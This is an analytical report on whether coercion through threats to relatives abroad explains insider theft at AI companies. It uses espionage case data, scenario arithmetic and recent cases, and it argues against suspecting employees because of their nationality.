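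Staff with security clearances have to report many of their foreign contacts, which gives someone under pressure a routine way to ask for help early. No general law requires this of private company staff, though a company can require it in its own rules. When a suspected spy approached a Google engineer at a gym, the engineer reported her. An employee on a temporary visa has more to lose by reporting, because losing the job can mean leaving the country. In 2025, Meta alone received approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled workers. If these employees keep quiet about threats, more of the threats will succeed.

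### An example with ten times the exposure

Suppose that coercion works only on people whose close relatives are within reach of a state willing to threaten them, and that such people are ten times as common among an AI company's staff as among the government's. Out of every 100 government spies, three are coerced and 97 are not. If nothing else changed, a company workforce as large as the government workforce that produced those 100 spies would produce 30 coerced spies and 97 others. The coerced share would be 30 out of 127, or 24%.

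This result matches the one from the odds formula when coerced spies were a tenth as likely as others to enter the data, because both calculations multiply the odds by ten. Here, though, the factor of ten represents an actual increase in coerced cases rather than a correction for cases missing from the data.

The result depends heavily on how common other thefts are. Of the recent spies, 37% acted mainly for money, so the table splits the 97 into 37 who acted for money and 60 who acted for other reasons. The split is approximate because the two coerced spies could also have acted mainly for money.

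| Assumption about the company | Coerced | For money | Other | Coerced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the government | 3 | 37 | 60 | 3% |
| Exposed group 5 times as large | 15 | 37 | 60 | 13% |
| Exposed group 10 times as large | 30 | 37 | 60 | 24% |
| The same, and theft for money 3 times as common | 30 | 111 | 60 | 15% |
| The same, and theft for money 10 times as common | 30 | 370 | 60 | 7% |
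| Exposed group 10 times as large, and all other theft 10 times as common | 30 | 370 | 600 | 3% |
| Exposed group 10 times as large, and threats twice as likely to succeed | 60 | 37 | 60 | 38% |

If only theft for money rose, it would have to become about 25 times as common to bring the coerced share back to 3%. A share lowered this way wouldn't make anyone safer. In every row with a group ten times as large, except the last, the company still has 30 coerced cases, and the share falls only because other thefts rise.

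The 3% starting figure is less certain than the arithmetic. It comes from two people out of 67, and with so few cases, any true rate between about 0.4% and 10% is compatible with that result. Multiplying the odds by ten turns this range into 4% to 54%. No one outside PERSEREC knows how those two people were coerced. If only one of the cases involved relatives, only half of the 3% would grow tenfold, and the result would be about 15%. If both were ordinary blackmail, the database would contain no recent case like the one in the example, so the calculation would have no starting figure.

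The factor of ten is also a guess. If 42% of a company's researchers had close family in China, a factor of ten would require the share among government staff to be about 4%. That seems possible after decades of screening, but no public data confirms it. If the government share were 10%, the factor would be about four and the result about 11%. Counting a company's lawyers, salespeople and office managers would probably lower the factor further, though most of them don't have access to the secrets that a foreign state would want.

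A share of espionage cases also doesn't measure how likely an employee is to spy. PERSEREC's 67 recent spies came from a cleared workforce of very roughly four million over 26 years. At that rate, a company with 5,000 staff would have one known spy about every 310 years, so even a single conviction at a firm of that size would put it far above the government rate. Looking only at firms where a theft has come to light exaggerates the true rate, but if thefts at AI companies are much more common than government espionage, the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the plain 24%.

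### Do the datasets understate the danger?

David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, comes close to this view. He testified to the House Select Committee on China in June and described a "highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal commercial and technological secrets through hacking, human agents, academic collaboration and investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

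If he is right, a database of citizens who mostly took government secrets will miss much of the activity. PERSEREC's single economic espionage case and the exposure example both support him. But a large campaign need not involve much coercion. Of the four methods he lists, only human agents clearly require someone to recruit an insider, and recruiters have many ways to persuade someone without threats. His quoted testimony doesn't mention threats to relatives.

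Metz and Tan write that fears of Chinese nationals stealing secrets for their government are "not unfounded", and they give the example of a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. This example shouldn't be counted as evidence of spying by AI company staff, because the hacker was not an employee. Metz and Tan also don't say that the hacker worked for China.

One case NCSC describes is more relevant. In April 2024 a court sentenced a Chinese student in Boston to nine months in prison for stalking and threatening another Chinese student, who had put up fliers supporting democracy in China. Among other things, he had threatened to alert China's security services so that they could target her family there. The case is good evidence that people regard such threats as credible. But the man was a student rather than an intelligence officer, and he wanted her to stop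 speaking, not to steal. A victim has much less to lose by staying silent than by committing a crime, so a threat strong enough to silence someone may not be strong enough to make them steal.

The strongest version of Shedd's case is therefore that PERSEREC's figures can't rule out a much larger share of coercion at AI companies, which is true. Showing that the share is larger would require documented threats against company staff, and none of the five prominent technology cases includes any.

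### Do money and ambition matter most everywhere?

Herbig writes that "Money has been the strongest motive for espionage by Americans," and her totals support this. The retired Los Angeles police intelligence chief who listed "sex, money, ego and ambition" applies the idea to China's approach to technology companies.

NCSC's examples show how strongly money and ambition can motivate people. Charles Lieber, then head of chemistry at Harvard, had a three-year contract under China's Thousand Talents Plan, a program to recruit foreign experts. The contract entitled him to as much as $50,000 a month, living expenses of up to $150,000 and about $1.5 million for joint research. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, agreed to a salary of about $86,000 a year, plus subsidies worth more than $700,000. He told his university that he needed a semester off to care for his newborn child,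 but spent nearly all of it in China.

Neither man is a clear example of espionage for money. A jury convicted Lieber of lying to federal authorities about his Chinese affiliation and of failing to report income, and Lewis pleaded guilty to fraud. NCSC says that joining a talent program is not in itself illegal. The offers are better evidence of what China's recruiters think will work than of why people steal. They are also likely to be overrepresented in the evidence, because contracts leave written records and telephone threats may not.

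People who sell information may also not know who the buyer is. NCSC describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients. The firm was a front for the Chinese military. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, believed his reports were going to Taiwan, but they went to China. People can thus help a government they would never have chosen to serve, even when neither loyalty nor threats are involved.

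When a theft from a technology company is unexplained, money and ambition are the best guess about the motive, though the company evidence consists of only two insiders whose motive is known. They are not the best guess in every setting. Among Americans who began spying after 1990, loyalty was as common a motive as money, and Russia's security service controlled the Estonian smugglers mainly by threatening to imprison them.

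### Can the data justify suspicion of individuals or nationalities?

At the same hearing as Shedd, John Yang, the head of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, called for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". According to Magnier, Yang and others accepted that the United States must curb China's efforts to acquire secrets but argued that treating students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects undermines American security. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025), a report by the think tank ITIF, calls worries about theft legitimate and recommends better security instead of alienating foreign researchers. Despite its warnings, NCSC says its concern is China's government, not Chinese people or Chinese Americans, whom that government often victimizes.

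The case against judging individuals by their family ties abroad is very strong, even on alarming assumptions. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 2,000 of whom have close relatives within a coercing state's reach. It suffers one insider theft every year, and 24% of the thieves are coerced. That makes about one coerced theft every four years, so each member of the exposed group has about a one in 8,300 chance of committing one in any given year. A manager who suspected one of the 2,000 because of where her parents live would almost certainly be wrong.

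In the Cato Institute's data, spying rates vary a great deal by country of birth, so group figures contain some information. A company could reasonably use them to decide how many people to train in handling threats against their families. But the figures don't record motives, so a company can't infer from them that its Chinese engineers are disloyal.

The US government has already applied a nationality rule to an AI company's staff. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic said it had received no details of the security concern behind the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official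 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, and that Anthropic turned the models off for every customer to comply.

The order was an export control measure, not a finding about Anthropic's staff. PERSEREC's data could not have supported it, because the database contains no foreign nationals. Such a rule also poorly targets the risk of coercion, since it excludes a Canadian with no family in any hostile state but admits a naturalized American whose parents live in Shanghai. It would have covered Ding, but his motive seems to have been money.

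Sheehan argues instead that the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. That 87 of the 100 researchers in his sample stayed is good evidence of the benefits. Case data can't settle the comparison, because nobody knows how many thefts go unnoticed or how much harm they do. His argument could hold even if the risk were quite large, as long as American companies would fall behind without these researchers.

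### What carries over

| Finding from the espionage datasets | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign tie is a circumstance, not a motive | Well | It does not depend on the workforce |
| A trait's share among offenders means little without its share among all staff | Well | It matters even more where most staff have the trait |
| Who benefited does not reveal why the person acted | Well | Ding's case turned on this difference |
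| Money is the most common main motive | In part | It fits both insiders with a known motive, but pay and prizes differ |
| Ego usually accompanies another motive | In part | Titles and startups are common rewards, but the cases are few |
| Divided loyalties became more common after 1990 | In part | Foreign ties are common at AI companies, but the code assumes US citizenship |
| Coercion is found among recruits and not volunteers | In part | It follows almost by definition, but nobody knows the mix of recruits and volunteers at companies |
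| Coercion became rarer after the 1970s | Not at all | The known cases mostly involved Soviet-bloc services and cleared Americans |
| Coercion played a part in 3% of recent cases | Not at all | It rests on two citizens, and exposure and other thefts both differ |
| The yearly rate of spying per employee | Not at all | Access, screening, pay and the crimes themselves all differ |
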